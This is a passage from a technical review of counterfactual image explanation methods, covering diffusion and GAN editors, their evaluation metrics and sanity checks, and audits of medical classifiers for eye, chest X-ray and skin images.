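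ε̂ = ε_0 + (1 + s)(ε_c − ε_0)

Here ε_0 is the noise that the network predicts with its own concepts, and ε_c is the noise it predicts with the changed ones. The preferred setting, s = 3, multiplies the difference between the two predictions by four. A gradient-based mask keeps the rest of the picture close to the original.

On CelebA faces, C-VCE flipped 97.9% of the predictions for smiling, compared with 99.8% for a version of Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), but changed the pixels 31% less on average. When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women's faces, the DVCE version flipped the prediction for 74.8% of the pictures and C-VCE for only 1.3%, because such faces are rare in the training data. Oueslati and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the pictures stay plausible. It also limits what C-VCE can explain, because if a classifier responded to beards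 on women's faces, C-VCE would be unable to show it.

Changing a single concept can also alter several attributes. When the researchers switched a face to "male", C-VCE kept the long hair but removed the makeup. They have tested the model only on faces, where CelebA supplies the concept labels. Few specialist datasets have such labels.

### Choosing a generator

The choice between StylEx and a diffusion or flow model depends first on the images available. For faces and everyday objects, an analyst can use one existing diffusion or flow model with any number of classifiers, while StylEx needs a new generator for each. For retinal or cell images, someone usually has to train or adapt a generator. Jeanneret and colleagues say diffusion models train more stably than GANs and cover a broader range of images. But diffusion training includes nothing like StylEx's classification loss, so if noise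 covers a small lesion, the model may not restore it. An analyst can check for this problem by comparing the classifier's outputs for a few hundred photographs before and after an unguided pass through the model. Adding less noise preserves more detail but limits how much the edit can change the image.

The choice of method also depends on access to the classifier. DiME, MaskDiME, CLEAR and StylEx all need its gradients. TIME and LeapFactual need only its outputs, so they can be used with a classifier behind an online service. LeapFactual, a 2025 flow method, moves an image's code towards noise under the old class and back under the new one. Bender and Morik's linear model can also learn from the outputs alone. For faces, another option is to run AttFind on a GAN trained without the classifier.

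A GAN trained with the classifier is still the most direct way to find out which attributes the classifier uses, provided there are tens of thousands of images. The GAN's coordinates can be tested one at a time on many images. A masked diffusion or flow edit separates regions but not attributes, so it may change the size of a pupil and the colour of the iris together. A diffusion autoencoder can separate these attributes if its image model represents both. But a masked edit is usually enough to investigate a single surprising prediction, and CLEAR is fast enough to repeat the edit with different noise and several mask sizes.

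## Checking by computation that the edit reflects the classifier

When a generator redraws a cat with larger pupils and the prediction changes to "dog", the cause may be the pupils, or it may be something else the generator changed, such as darker fur or an added pattern too faint to see. Researchers usually compare methods by how often the prediction changes, how realistic the images look, how close they stay to the originals, how many attributes change and how varied the edits are. A method can do well on all five measures without showing what the classifier responds to.

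### What the common measures miss

The flip rate is the easiest check to pass. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) points out that ordinary classifiers change their predictions after perturbations too small to see. A method could also score 100% by replacing every cat image with the same photograph of a dog.

A related measure, COUT, accounts for how much of the image changes. It gradually copies the edited pixels into the original, starting with those that changed most, and tracks the probabilities of both classes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* gives the score as the area under the target class's curve minus the area under the original class's curve. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when a few pixels are enough to change the prediction, so an adversarial edit of a single pixel could score nearly 1.

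FID, the measure of realism in the earlier comparisons, uses the means μ and covariances Σ of a standard vision network's features:

FID = ‖μ_F − μ_CF‖² + Tr(Σ_F + Σ_CF − 2√(Σ_F Σ_CF))

where F stands for the originals, CF for the counterfactual images and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Means of 2 and 2.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 give 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

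FID describes a whole set of pictures, so it can't show whether a particular edit is good. It also favours methods that change little, because most pixels in the original and edited pictures are identical. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would score a perfect 0. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* therefore splits the photographs into two sets, edits one and compares it with the other. Differences between methods look much smaller with this version, called sFID. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison on smiles, DiME's FID was eight times that of CLEAR, but its sFID was only 1.6 times as high (27.7 against 17.4).

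The simplest measure of closeness is the L1 distance, the average absolute difference between pixels. If an edit darkens 400 pixels around the pupils by 0.5 in a 256 × 256 picture, the distance is 400 × 0.5 / 65,536 ≈ 0.003. Invisible noise that changes every pixel by 0.002 has a distance of 0.002, so it counts as the better edit. LPIPS compares the activations of image patches in a trained network instead of pixels, and it matches human perception better. But preferring edits with a low LPIPS still favours faint changes over obvious ones.

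Diversity is usually the average LPIPS between several edits of the same photograph. It shows whether a method finds more than one answer, but random changes to the background raise it too.

### Counting attributes requires an attribute detector

Researchers count how many attributes an edit changes by running the original and edited pictures through a network that recognises the 40 attributes of CelebA. The average count is called the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC). They use a second measure, the correlation difference (CD), to check whether attributes change together as they do in real faces.

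A method that does well on one of these two measures tends to do worse on the other. For smiles, Zeng and colleagues report that RCSB changed the fewest attributes, 1.22 on average, but had the second-worst CD of nine methods (3.22). DiME changed 2.63 on average and had the second-best CD (1.82). If smiles usually go with raised cheeks, an edit that changes only the mouth departs from that pattern. An analyst who wants to separate the two attributes should therefore not aim for a low CD.

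Both measures depend on the detector, which learned from CelebA's unreliable labels. For images other than faces, there is usually no such detector. Zeng and colleagues report MNAC and CD for faces but not for the animals in ImageNet, where they compare overall features from a general vision network. For retinal or cell images, someone would first have to list the attributes and label thousands of pictures, and the list couldn't include an attribute that nobody had noticed.

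*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) also relies on trained predictors to check whether an edit changed the intended attribute. But its composition metric needs no labels. It measures how much an image changes when the generator reproduces it without any edit, which is the same baseline that StylEx and DiME need.

### Why realism and closeness are the wrong targets

Most methods look for the closest realistic picture that changes the prediction. This search can stop at the kind of local quirk that Bender and colleagues warn about.

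Suppose the "cat" logit for a picture of a cat is 3 higher than the "dog" logit. Enlarging the pupils in six steps changes this gap to 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. Blurring the background leaves the gap at 3, except at the second step, where it falls to −0.2. All these pictures are realistic. If the steps are of equal size, the search will choose the blur, because it flips the prediction in two steps instead of four. Averaging each value with its two neighbours prevents this. The gap at the second blur step becomes (3 − 0.2 + 3) / 3 ≈ 1.9, so the blur no longer flips the prediction, while the gap at the fourth pupil step stays at −1.

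In place of realism and closeness, Bender and colleagues propose three criteria, which they adapt from Swartout and Moore's 1993 work on expert systems.

| Criterion | What it requires | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The change is plausible, and the classifier responds to it robustly | Non-adversarial rate and dominant rate |
| Understandability | Only a few meaningful features change | Sparsity = 1 − avg(\|Δ\|) / max(\|Δ\|) |
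| Sufficiency | Different edits show the different features that affect the output | Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) |

The non-adversarial rate, NA, is the share of successful edits that also flip the prediction of a copy of the classifier. The copy is trained from different random weights to imitate the original's outputs. An edit that works only because of the original's particular weights will probably fail on the copy. The dominant rate applies when the classifier is known to rely mainly on one of two features. It compares how often the edits change that feature with how often the classifier's predictions follow it.

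In the other two formulas, Δ lists how much each attribute changed. The average in the sparsity formula leaves out the largest change, so if four attributes change by 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, sparsity is 1 − 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.89. Two edits have a diversity of 0 if they change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 if they change entirely different attributes. Computing Δ requires an attribute detector or known image factors, so these two measures have the same limitation as MNAC, which NA avoids.

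### Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender and colleagues built Smooth Counterfactual Explorer to meet these criteria. It works as follows:

1. Train a smoother substitute for the classifier. The substitute learns to match the classifier's outputs, including on blends of two pictures and on adversarially perturbed ones, and has activation functions without sharp corners.
2. Pass the picture through a diffusion model and follow the substitute's gradient towards the other class. Computing the gradient through the denoising steps suppresses unrealistic changes.
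3. After each step, restore the original pixels wherever the change is small. This keeps the edit sparse.
4. Stop when the original classifier changes its prediction.
5. Start again, but block the changes that earlier edits made, so that the next edit has to use a different feature.
6. Group similar edits across the dataset and rank the groups.

In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) replace the specially trained diffusion model with an existing large generator, but they still train a substitute for each classifier.

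Like the helper in Augustin and colleagues' method, the substitute could introduce features of its own. Training it on the classifier's outputs makes this less likely, and the fourth step ensures that the edit works on the real classifier. But the changes a viewer sees were still selected using the substitute's gradient.

Bender and colleagues compared four methods on faces, on synthetic squares and on tissue images from Camelyon17, a cancer dataset. For the "tag" rows, they added a copyright mark that correlated with smiling to the face pictures. In the squares, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, but background brightness is a shortcut. In the tissue images, the hospital is the shortcut. Each cell gives the flip rate, followed by NA.

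| Task | Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations | DiME | FastDiME | Smooth Counterfactual Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99% / 98% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 78% | 81% / 93% |
| Blond hair | 51% / 80% | 92% / 64% | 75% / 52% | 91% / 98% |
| Smiling with tag | 34% / 56% | 89% / 12% | 58% / 15% | 94% / 100% |
| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 59% / 55% | 90% / 16% | 75% / 11% | 67% / 64% |
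| Squares | 3% / 100% | 32% / 28% | 24% / 37% | 100% / 96% |
| Tissue | 57% / 29% | 93% / 45% | 78% / 60% | 53% / 100% |

The flip rate can be very misleading. With the tag, DiME flipped 89% of the predictions, but only about one in eight of these edits also flipped the copy. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer had the highest NA in four of the six settings. Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations had an NA of 100% on the squares, but only for the 3% of pictures it flipped.

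The dominant rate shows which feature the edits changed. The squares classifier had learned to rely on the background, and Smooth Counterfactual Explorer changed the background about as often as it should (104%). The rate was 37% for Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME, so someone looking at DiME's pictures would have missed the shortcut.

When mechanisms were removed one at a time on the squares, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2% without the smooth substitute, and NA fell from 96% to 41% without the diffusion model. No longer blocking earlier changes mainly reduced diversity, from 96% to 7%.

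### Can the edits help repair the classifier?

Bender and colleagues also measured whether the edits are useful for correcting a shortcut. A simulated user, who knows the true class, looks at each edit that changed the prediction. If the edit changed only the shortcut, the picture goes back into the training data with its original label. After retraining, the gain is the share of errors that disappeared on test images without the false correlation:

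gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

The gain is the improvement divided by the distance from the starting value to 100%, so going from 60% to 84% is a gain of 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer's gain was 93% on the squares, 70% on the tagged faces and 22% on the tissue images, compared with 9%, 38% and 16% for the best competing method.

Gain matters because NA has a flaw, as Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026). Some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern also flips the copy's prediction, so it gets a high NA even though it shows a viewer nothing. It can also score well on sparsity and diversity if it fools the attribute detector.

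They found signs of this in Smooth Counterfactual Explorer's results. They displayed every edit for sixteen randomly chosen faces, and many of the successful ones added masks and strange textures to the face. The original study had reported edits that covered a smile with heavy makeup or drew a black outline around the face without changing the smile, but it counted them as evidence of diversity.

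In the new experiments on blond hair, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer had an NA of 97% and a gain of 23%. DiDAE, the successor to Bender and Morik's diffusion autoencoder, had a lower NA (83%) but a higher gain (36%). The comparison isn't entirely even, because DiDAE is the researchers' new method and they ran Smooth Counterfactual Explorer only once on this task. But the two measures can clearly rank the methods differently.

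Measuring gain requires a known shortcut and test data in which that shortcut no longer predicts the class. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that repair with counterfactual images improved generalisation more consistently than the other methods they compared. They also found that validation sets often contain too few of the rare cases, such as smiling faces without the tag, to choose settings reliably. In an audit of an unknown retinal classifier, the analyst usually has neither the shortcut nor the balanced test data. Gain is therefore better for choosing a method on a benchmark than for checking one explanation. An analyst can draw a random sample of unselected edits, like the sixteen faces, in any domain.

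### Controls that need no names

An analyst can test whether an edit depends on the classifier without having to name what the edit changed. The table lists the main controls and labels those that extend published tests "Proposal".

| Control | Warning sign | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with random weights or labels | The edits look the same as before | Published for saliency maps; random weights also for edited images |
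| Copy that imitates the classifier | The edits don't flip the copy | Published as NA |
| Second classifier trained on the same labels | Depends on the copy's result, as explained below | Proposal, based on NA |
| Generator trained without the classifier | It can draw the attribute, but the effect disappears | Published as a comparison of flip rates |
| Random edits of equal size | They change the output as much as the chosen edit | Proposal, based on random concept vectors |
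| Second generator | It leads to a different attribute | Proposal |

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two tests for saliency maps. One replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trains a classifier on shuffled labels, so it can't learn real differences between the classes. An explanation should change in both cases. Guided Backpropagation, a saliency method, failed the first test because its maps kept showing the same edges. Two other kinds of heatmap passed both tests in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020).

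*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the weight test to edits that strengthen a chosen class in a photograph of a bird. With the trained network, the bird changed towards the chosen species. With some layers randomised, it changed towards seemingly random targets, and with more randomised it stopped changing. If edits made with a randomised cat/dog classifier still show rounder pupils, that change must come from the generator or a helper network.

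Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) shows that an explanation can pass simply because it contains random noise. Diffusion edits vary between runs, so edits made with the trained and the randomised classifier should differ more than edits from two runs with the trained one. The paper also shows that randomising the upper layers leaves some properties of the activations almost unchanged, so some similarity between the edits does not prove that the explanation failed.

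StylEx's generator could reproduce the classifier's output by drawing a faint pattern that the classifier detects but people don't. One way to check is to make the same edit with a generator trained without the classifier's output, since nothing in its training would teach it to draw such a pattern. If this generator can enlarge the pupils and the logits change by a similar amount, the pupils are probably responsible. The test is uninformative if the generator can't draw the attribute, as the standard generator in *Explaining in Style* couldn't draw retinal lesions.

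**Random edits of equal size.** A classifier may react to any change of a certain size. To test this, an analyst can make many random edits that alter the picture as much as the chosen one, measured for example by LPIPS. Suppose enlarging the pupils raises the "dog" logit by 1.6, and 2 of 99 random edits raise it at least as much. Then

p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03

so the effect is unlikely to come from the size of the change alone. The analyst must use new pictures for this test. If a search such as AttFind picked the strongest of 9,088 coordinates, the winner will look exceptional on the pictures that selected it, even if no coordinate has a real effect.

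An analyst can repeat the edits with a second generator. If a GAN and a diffusion model both produce larger pupils, the result probably doesn't depend on how one of them draws eyes. If nobody has named the changes, the analyst can run the original and edited pictures through a general vision network, subtract the original's features from the edited picture's, and compare the average changes from the two generators by cosine similarity. Agreement is weaker evidence when both generators learned from the same pictures, because both may have missed the same rare lesion or learned the same link between pupils and lighting.

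It also helps to check that an edit changed what it was supposed to change. Bender, Kunz and colleagues studied a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. They changed one unit of a sparse autoencoder at a time, generated an image from the result and ran it through the real classifier. They then encoded the new image to see whether the unit had moved in the intended direction. According to a linear approximation of the classifier, changing one unit should have flipped 309 predictions, enough to rank it second among the units, but only 4 flips passed both checks. For the unit that represents jets of water, a shortcut they had planted, 92 of the 444 expected flips passed.

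### An illustrative case with two classifiers

Suppose an analyst enlarges the pupils in 100 cat pictures, and the audited classifier changes its prediction to "dog" for 90 of them. A second classifier, trained independently on the same pictures and labels, does so for 85. These invented numbers show how to read such a test.

The two totals don't determine how many pictures flipped both classifiers. The number is between 75 (90 + 85 − 100) and 85, so between 83% and 94% of the edits that flipped the audited classifier also flipped the second one. The analyst should report the exact overlap. The difference between 90 and 85 is weak evidence that the edits work better on the audited classifier. Even if all 85 were among the 90, leaving five pictures that flipped only the audited classifier, an exact test would give p = 0.06.

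The classifiers' agreement suggests that something in the training data links the edited pictures with dogs. It could be a real difference between the animals or a shortcut, such as dogs being photographed indoors in dim light. Both classifiers would learn the shortcut, so their agreement can't rule it out. They could also agree because an adversarial pattern works on both networks, or because the edit changed much more than the pupils. Random edits and a second generator help test these possibilities.

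The 90 flips are direct evidence that the audited classifier responds to the edited pictures. The second classifier's 85 flips make it less likely that this response is a quirk of the audited classifier's weights. Because the two classifiers behave almost the same way, the flips don't explain how the audited one differs from others.

A low number for the second classifier would be harder to interpret. The audited classifier might have a quirk, or it might have learned a stable habit that the second one didn't. An edit that reveals such a habit is a good explanation of the audited classifier, even though it doesn't transfer. Adding a copy that imitates the audited classifier helps to separate these cases:

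| Audited classifier | Copy | Independent classifier | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88 | 85 | Both classifiers learned it from the data |
| 90 | 88 | 12 | The audited classifier has a stable habit of its own |
| 90 | 15 | 12 | The edit probably exploits a quirk of one set of weights |

The copy can only learn a response that shows in the outputs it is trained on. If the audited classifier responds to rulers but the copy's training pictures contain none, the copy won't learn that response, and an edit that accurately reflects it will look like a quirk. The analyst should therefore train the copy on pictures that include the edited attribute, or at least vary as widely as the edits do.

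## Having specialists interpret generated attributes in medicine and microscopy

After the computational checks, an analyst may know that a classifier responds to an edit but not what the edit shows. In medicine and biology, interpreting the edit usually takes a specialist. That interpretation is only a starting point, because a single edit tends to involve several claims that need separate checks.

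*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit to photographs of the eye that made a classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin, the sign of anaemia. The engineers described the change as eye makeup. A medical expert suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a proxy for sex, because women wear it more and have low haemoglobin more often. The wider panel noticed that the only change was that black eyeliner became thicker and denser.

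An analyst can check the description by looking at more edits, and can use counts from the dataset to check whether women in these photographs really wear more eyeliner and have lower haemoglobin.

### From 5,952 coordinates to 15 attributes

Lang and colleagues trained StylEx, the GAN that changes one style coordinate at a time, for eight classifiers.

| Images | What the classifier predicts | AUROC | Attributes that passed the filter | Attributes the panel discussed |
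|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

The target for the classifiers was an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, since good performance shows that the images contain relevant information. The classifiers for blood sugar and smoking score well below that. An edited image can still help explain such a classifier, but it is weaker evidence about what smoking, for example, does to the eye.

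The supplement gives a selection rule that differs from the original AttFind:

1. Discard the 2,048 coordinates in the generator's first two layers, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. This leaves 3,904.
2. Turn each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 pictures, half from each class.
3. For each class, find the share of pictures whose predicted probability changes by more than 0.15.
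4. Keep the coordinate if this share exceeds X% in both classes, or 2X% in one of them.
5. Discard it if turning it up and turning it down do not have opposite effects.

With X = 10, a coordinate passes if it affects 12% of the healthy pictures and 13% of the diseased ones, or 3% and 22%, but fails if it affects 3% and 15%. Because Lang and colleagues adjusted X for each classifier to keep roughly ten attributes, the numbers in the table do not show how many attributes a classifier uses.

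Because the rule measures changes in probability and not in logits, it also favours attributes that matter in borderline pictures.

In all, 42 attributes passed. The panel didn't have time for all of them, so one expert in each domain chose 15 based on how clear each change was, whether it repeated another, and whether it looked physiologically plausible. The last criterion is risky when the aim is to find something new, since an unknown sign may well look implausible at first. It also means we can't use the proportion of familiar signs among the 15 to judge how medically sound the classifiers are.

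### How the panel worked

The panel for chest X-rays had seven members, including a radiologist, and the panel for eye images had eight, including two ophthalmologists. Both included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a specialist in how people use technology. For each attribute, the panel watched five animated images in which the attribute and the classifier's prediction changed together. The medical experts wrote their descriptions first, and the social scientists then added their own while consulting the medical notes. Each member reviewed all the notes alone and searched the literature before the group discussion. If several explanations remained plausible, the panel recorded them all, along with questions for further research.

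This procedure is good for producing explanations but poor for testing them, because the members could see the predictions, later readers knew what earlier ones had written, and six of the study's authors took part.

Corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age, shows the value of hiding the prediction. The medical experts first saw the ring thicken without knowing how the classifier's prediction changed. They expected a thicker ring to go with worse blood sugar, since blood sugar control tends to deteriorate with age. But it made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar. Researchers who knew the data then pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme for people with diabetes. The programme refers the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are healthier than average. Plots of blood sugar and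 eye disease against age supported this explanation. If the experts had known the direction from the start, they might have settled for a biological reason why the ring goes with low blood sugar.

### Known signs and confounders

Many of the attributes were signs that doctors already knew. For cataract, the edits added spokes of clouding to the lens and dimmed the red reflection from the retina. Paler blood vessels on the white of the eye raised the prediction of low haemoglobin. Wider retinal veins raised the prediction of smoking, and narrower retinal arteries raised the prediction of high blood pressure. On chest X-rays, an enlarged left side of the heart and a wider space between the lungs raised the prediction of an abnormality.

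These results are useful positive controls because they show that the method can bring out a real sign. The unfamiliar attributes are still only candidate signs, because the same method also brought out eyeliner, which is not a sign of disease.

Lang and colleagues could investigate the eyeliner because they had also trained the classifier to predict sex and age. The edit that thickened the eyeliner raised the predicted probabilities of both low haemoglobin and "female". A stricter check would compare women who wear eyeliner with women of similar age who don't. If eyeliner was still associated with low haemoglobin, sex could not be the whole explanation.

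A second confounder was the exposure of chest X-rays. Darker pictures made the classifier more likely to predict an abnormality. The panel's main explanation was that staff X-ray sicker patients at the bedside with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. Huang and colleagues found a shortcut with the same origin in their chest X-ray classifier. Lang and colleagues describe the attribute inconsistently, calling the darker pictures overexposed in their results but referring to underexposure in their summary and low exposure in their discussion. Reporting the pictures' average brightness would have avoided this confusion and let others compare bedside films with standard ones.

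A higher collarbone, relative to the top of the lungs, lowered the classifier's predicted probability that the patient was Black. Collarbones tend to appear higher on bedside films. Because hospitals admit Black patients more often, the panel expected more bedside films among them, which would have produced the opposite effect. In this dataset, however, front-to-back films, the type taken at the bedside, made up 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of white patients. The classifier's behaviour therefore fits its training data, although it contradicts what the literature suggested. Lang and colleagues still regard the explanation as incomplete.

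### A sign of sex in the retina

Ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph, so any attribute this classifier uses to predict it could be a discovery. The panel discussed only one attribute, in which the blood vessels of the choroid (the layer behind the retina) became more visible as the prediction moved towards "male".

Earlier research had suggested the reverse. The panel suspected the dataset, because short-sightedness and eye pigmentation both affect how visible the choroid is, and the men and women in the data may have differed in either. The photographs came from UK Biobank, whose volunteers were aged 40 to 69 and, in this sample, 91.6% white. Lang and colleagues nevertheless list retinal sex differences among their previously unknown findings, and their discussion presents the attribute as further evidence that the choroid differs between men and women. This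 evidence is weak because the direction of the difference disagrees with the earlier work and the panel did not discuss the other five attributes that had passed the filter.

Lang and colleagues call all such interpretations hypotheses, mainly because their method does not test causation. StylEx shows what changes a classifier's output, and the classifier may have learned any correlation in its training data. For example, the wider veins linked to smoking may reflect heart disease, which is so common among smokers that the two are hard to separate. A single photograph also can't show whether a supposed cause came before its effect.

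In the X-rays the panel reviewed, more conspicuous bones raised the classifier's predicted probability that the patient was Black. Published averages for bone density offer a biological explanation, but the panel's social scientists objected that nutrition and environmental exposure also affect bones, and that the dataset recorded neither. Without their objection, the report might have presented an effect of living conditions as biological.

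To test the retinal hypothesis, researchers could compare how visible the choroidal vessels are in men and women with the same degree of short-sightedness and similar pigmentation. If the difference disappears, it came from how those two factors were distributed in the dataset rather than from sex itself.

### Five skin classifiers and ten generators

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a stricter design in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, whose networks they extracted from the installation files. Two more, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research. The fifth, which they call SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of a competition winner.

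They trained two generators for each classifier, one on 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope and the other on 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

They started from Progressive Exaggeration, in which a generator redraws a photograph to produce a requested classifier output, and changed it in three ways.

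**The discriminator no longer receives the requested output.** In the original method, the discriminator compares an edited picture with real pictures that receive the same output from the classifier. Suppose most pictures that a classifier labels malignant contain a ruler, though the classifier doesn't use rulers. The discriminator would then be more likely to classify a "malignant" picture without a ruler as fake, and the generator would learn to add one. DeGrave and colleagues' discriminator only checks whether a picture looks real, regardless of the classifier's output, which removes this incentive to add rulers.

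**The generator has a different architecture.** It preserves fine details such as hair, which turned out to affect some of the classifiers.

**The edits can be larger.** The generator minimises

L_GAN + L_f + λ L_cyc

where L_GAN penalises unrealistic pictures, L_f penalises outputs that differ from the requested one, and L_cyc penalises edits that the generator can't reverse. The original method used λ = 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it until they could see the changes, and settled on 3.

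They also made two edits of every photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant, and compared the two edits with each other. If the generator blurs all its output, both edits are blurred, so the blur does not show up as a difference.

These changes don't guarantee that every difference affects the classifier. Attributes that usually occur together can still change together, and DeGrave and colleagues concede that their generators may mix skin tone with lighting.

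### What two dermatologists saw

Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which picture was "malignant" or which classifier the pair came from. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma, then listed every attribute that differed and which picture showed it more strongly. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers then grouped these answers into a list of standard attributes for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new ones.

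The final set contained 192 photographs. Each had one pair per classifier, and with five classifiers that made 960 pairs. At about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, that is about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist.

For every classifier, the dermatologists noted darker pigmentation of the lesion more often than any other difference, and they noted it in most pairs. It nearly always appeared in the "malignant" picture, as dermatologists would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. Other differences also matched medical practice, such as more colours in the lesion and, for three of the classifiers, an irregular pigment network.

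The skin around the lesion also affected the classifiers' predictions, though DeGrave and colleagues found no literature in which dermatologists use it this way. More textured skin, with visible grooves, went with a benign prediction for Scanoma and ModelDerm but rarely appeared for the other classifiers. In one case, Scanoma classified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Pinker skin appeared in up to 42% of the dermoscopic pairs for one classifier, and it favoured a benign prediction for some classifiers and a malignant one for others. In the clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently went with a malignant prediction, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin.

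DeGrave and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how often each dermatologist and each classifier agreed on which picture looked more malignant. The order of the pictures was random, so chance agreement is 50%. Choosing the same picture in 75% of pairs would give a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, and 40% would give −0.2. Kappa was generally positive and highest for Scanoma on both types of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. For ModelDerm, agreement was poor on clinical photographs. It was negative on dermoscopic images, where the dermatologists tended to choose the picture that ModelDerm classified as benign.

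These kappas compare people with classifiers, so they don't show whether the two dermatologists noticed the same attributes. This matters because agreement on dermoscopic terms can be low. The scores for each attribute average the two dermatologists, so an attribute that one noted in 40% of pairs and the other never noted gets the same 20% as one that each noted in 20%. The two counts could easily be reported separately.

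### What screening and attention leave out

Before the dermatologists described any differences, DeGrave and colleagues removed pairs that failed to produce the intended predictions and pairs in which a dermatologist saw artifacts. To compare the classifiers on the same photographs, they kept only photographs whose pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 of the 889 clinical photographs. Even generators that usually produce acceptable pairs could leave so few, because if each classifier's pairs passed independently 63% of the time, only about 10% of the photographs (0.63⁵) would pass for all five.

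The photographs that pass screening may be unrepresentative. Pairs are more likely to fail when the lesion is unusual, when the classifier's output is hard to change or when the relevant attribute is hard to generate. If a classifier relied on scaly skin and the generators produced scales badly, screening would remove the pairs that showed this reliance. An analyst can look for this bias by comparing the diagnoses, skin tones and classifier outputs of the accepted and rejected photographs, and by having the specialists describe a random sample of the rejected pairs.

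The frequencies also depend on what specialists notice. If a generator slightly changes skin colour in 80% of pairs and dermatologists notice the change in 20% of those, it will appear in 16% of their notes. A change in hair that occurs in only 30% of pairs, but that they notice 90% of the time, will appear in 27%. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn against reading the frequencies as a measure of how strongly a classifier responds to an attribute. To estimate how much specialists miss, an analyst could include some pairs with a known artificial change, such as a slight shift in colour, and count how often they report it.

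Specialists may not notice some attributes at all. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation that includes the study, discusses evidence that medical classifiers use attributes people find hard to recognise. People might be able to learn to recognise some of these, while others could resemble adversarial patterns. A dermatologist can't describe either kind until somebody has seen it.

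### Testing a colour without the generator

To check the finding about pink skin, DeGrave and colleagues altered the colour of the real photographs directly. They used a colour space with separate coordinates for lightness (L\*) and for hue and saturation (u\* and v\*), and moved every pixel of an image by the same amount in u\* and v\*:

(L\*, u\*, v\*) → (L\*, u\* + 20 cos θ, v\* + 20 sin θ)

The angle θ determines the tint, and a distance of 20 made the changes visible but still plausible. They applied these changes to all 20,260 dermoscopic images and reran the five classifiers.

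A pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as in the generated pairs. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. The dermatologists had described "pinker skin", but a uniform tint was enough to reproduce the effect, so it could come from a camera setting or a lamp as well as from the patient's skin.

This test is stronger evidence than the generated pairs because it uses no generator and changes only the colour. DeGrave and colleagues could not test skin texture in the same way, since no reliable tool adds grooves to skin without altering anything else. The finding about texture therefore rests on the generated pairs and on two people's descriptions of them.

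Later versions of the study use more careful wording. The preprint says that some classifiers base their decisions partly on irregular pigment networks, whereas DeGrave's dissertation says that the edited pictures showed such networks. The abstract of the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), also puts the classifiers' "reasoning" in quotation marks.

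### Finding differences between cells

In microscopy, even specialists may have no word for a difference they see between images. Biologists often want to know what a drug does to cells, but cells vary so much that a small effect is hard to see by comparing treated cells with untreated ones. A generator can help by showing the same cells with and without the effect.

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) adapts ideas from StylEx to a diffusion model for microscopy. As in StylEx, the model redraws a picture from an encoder's code and the classifier's output, and training rewards it for preserving that output. The classifier's outputs for the original and redrawn pictures match well, which Bourou and colleagues take as a sign that the redrawn pictures contain no adversarial artifacts. But training rewards this match, so a test on an independent classifier would be more convincing.

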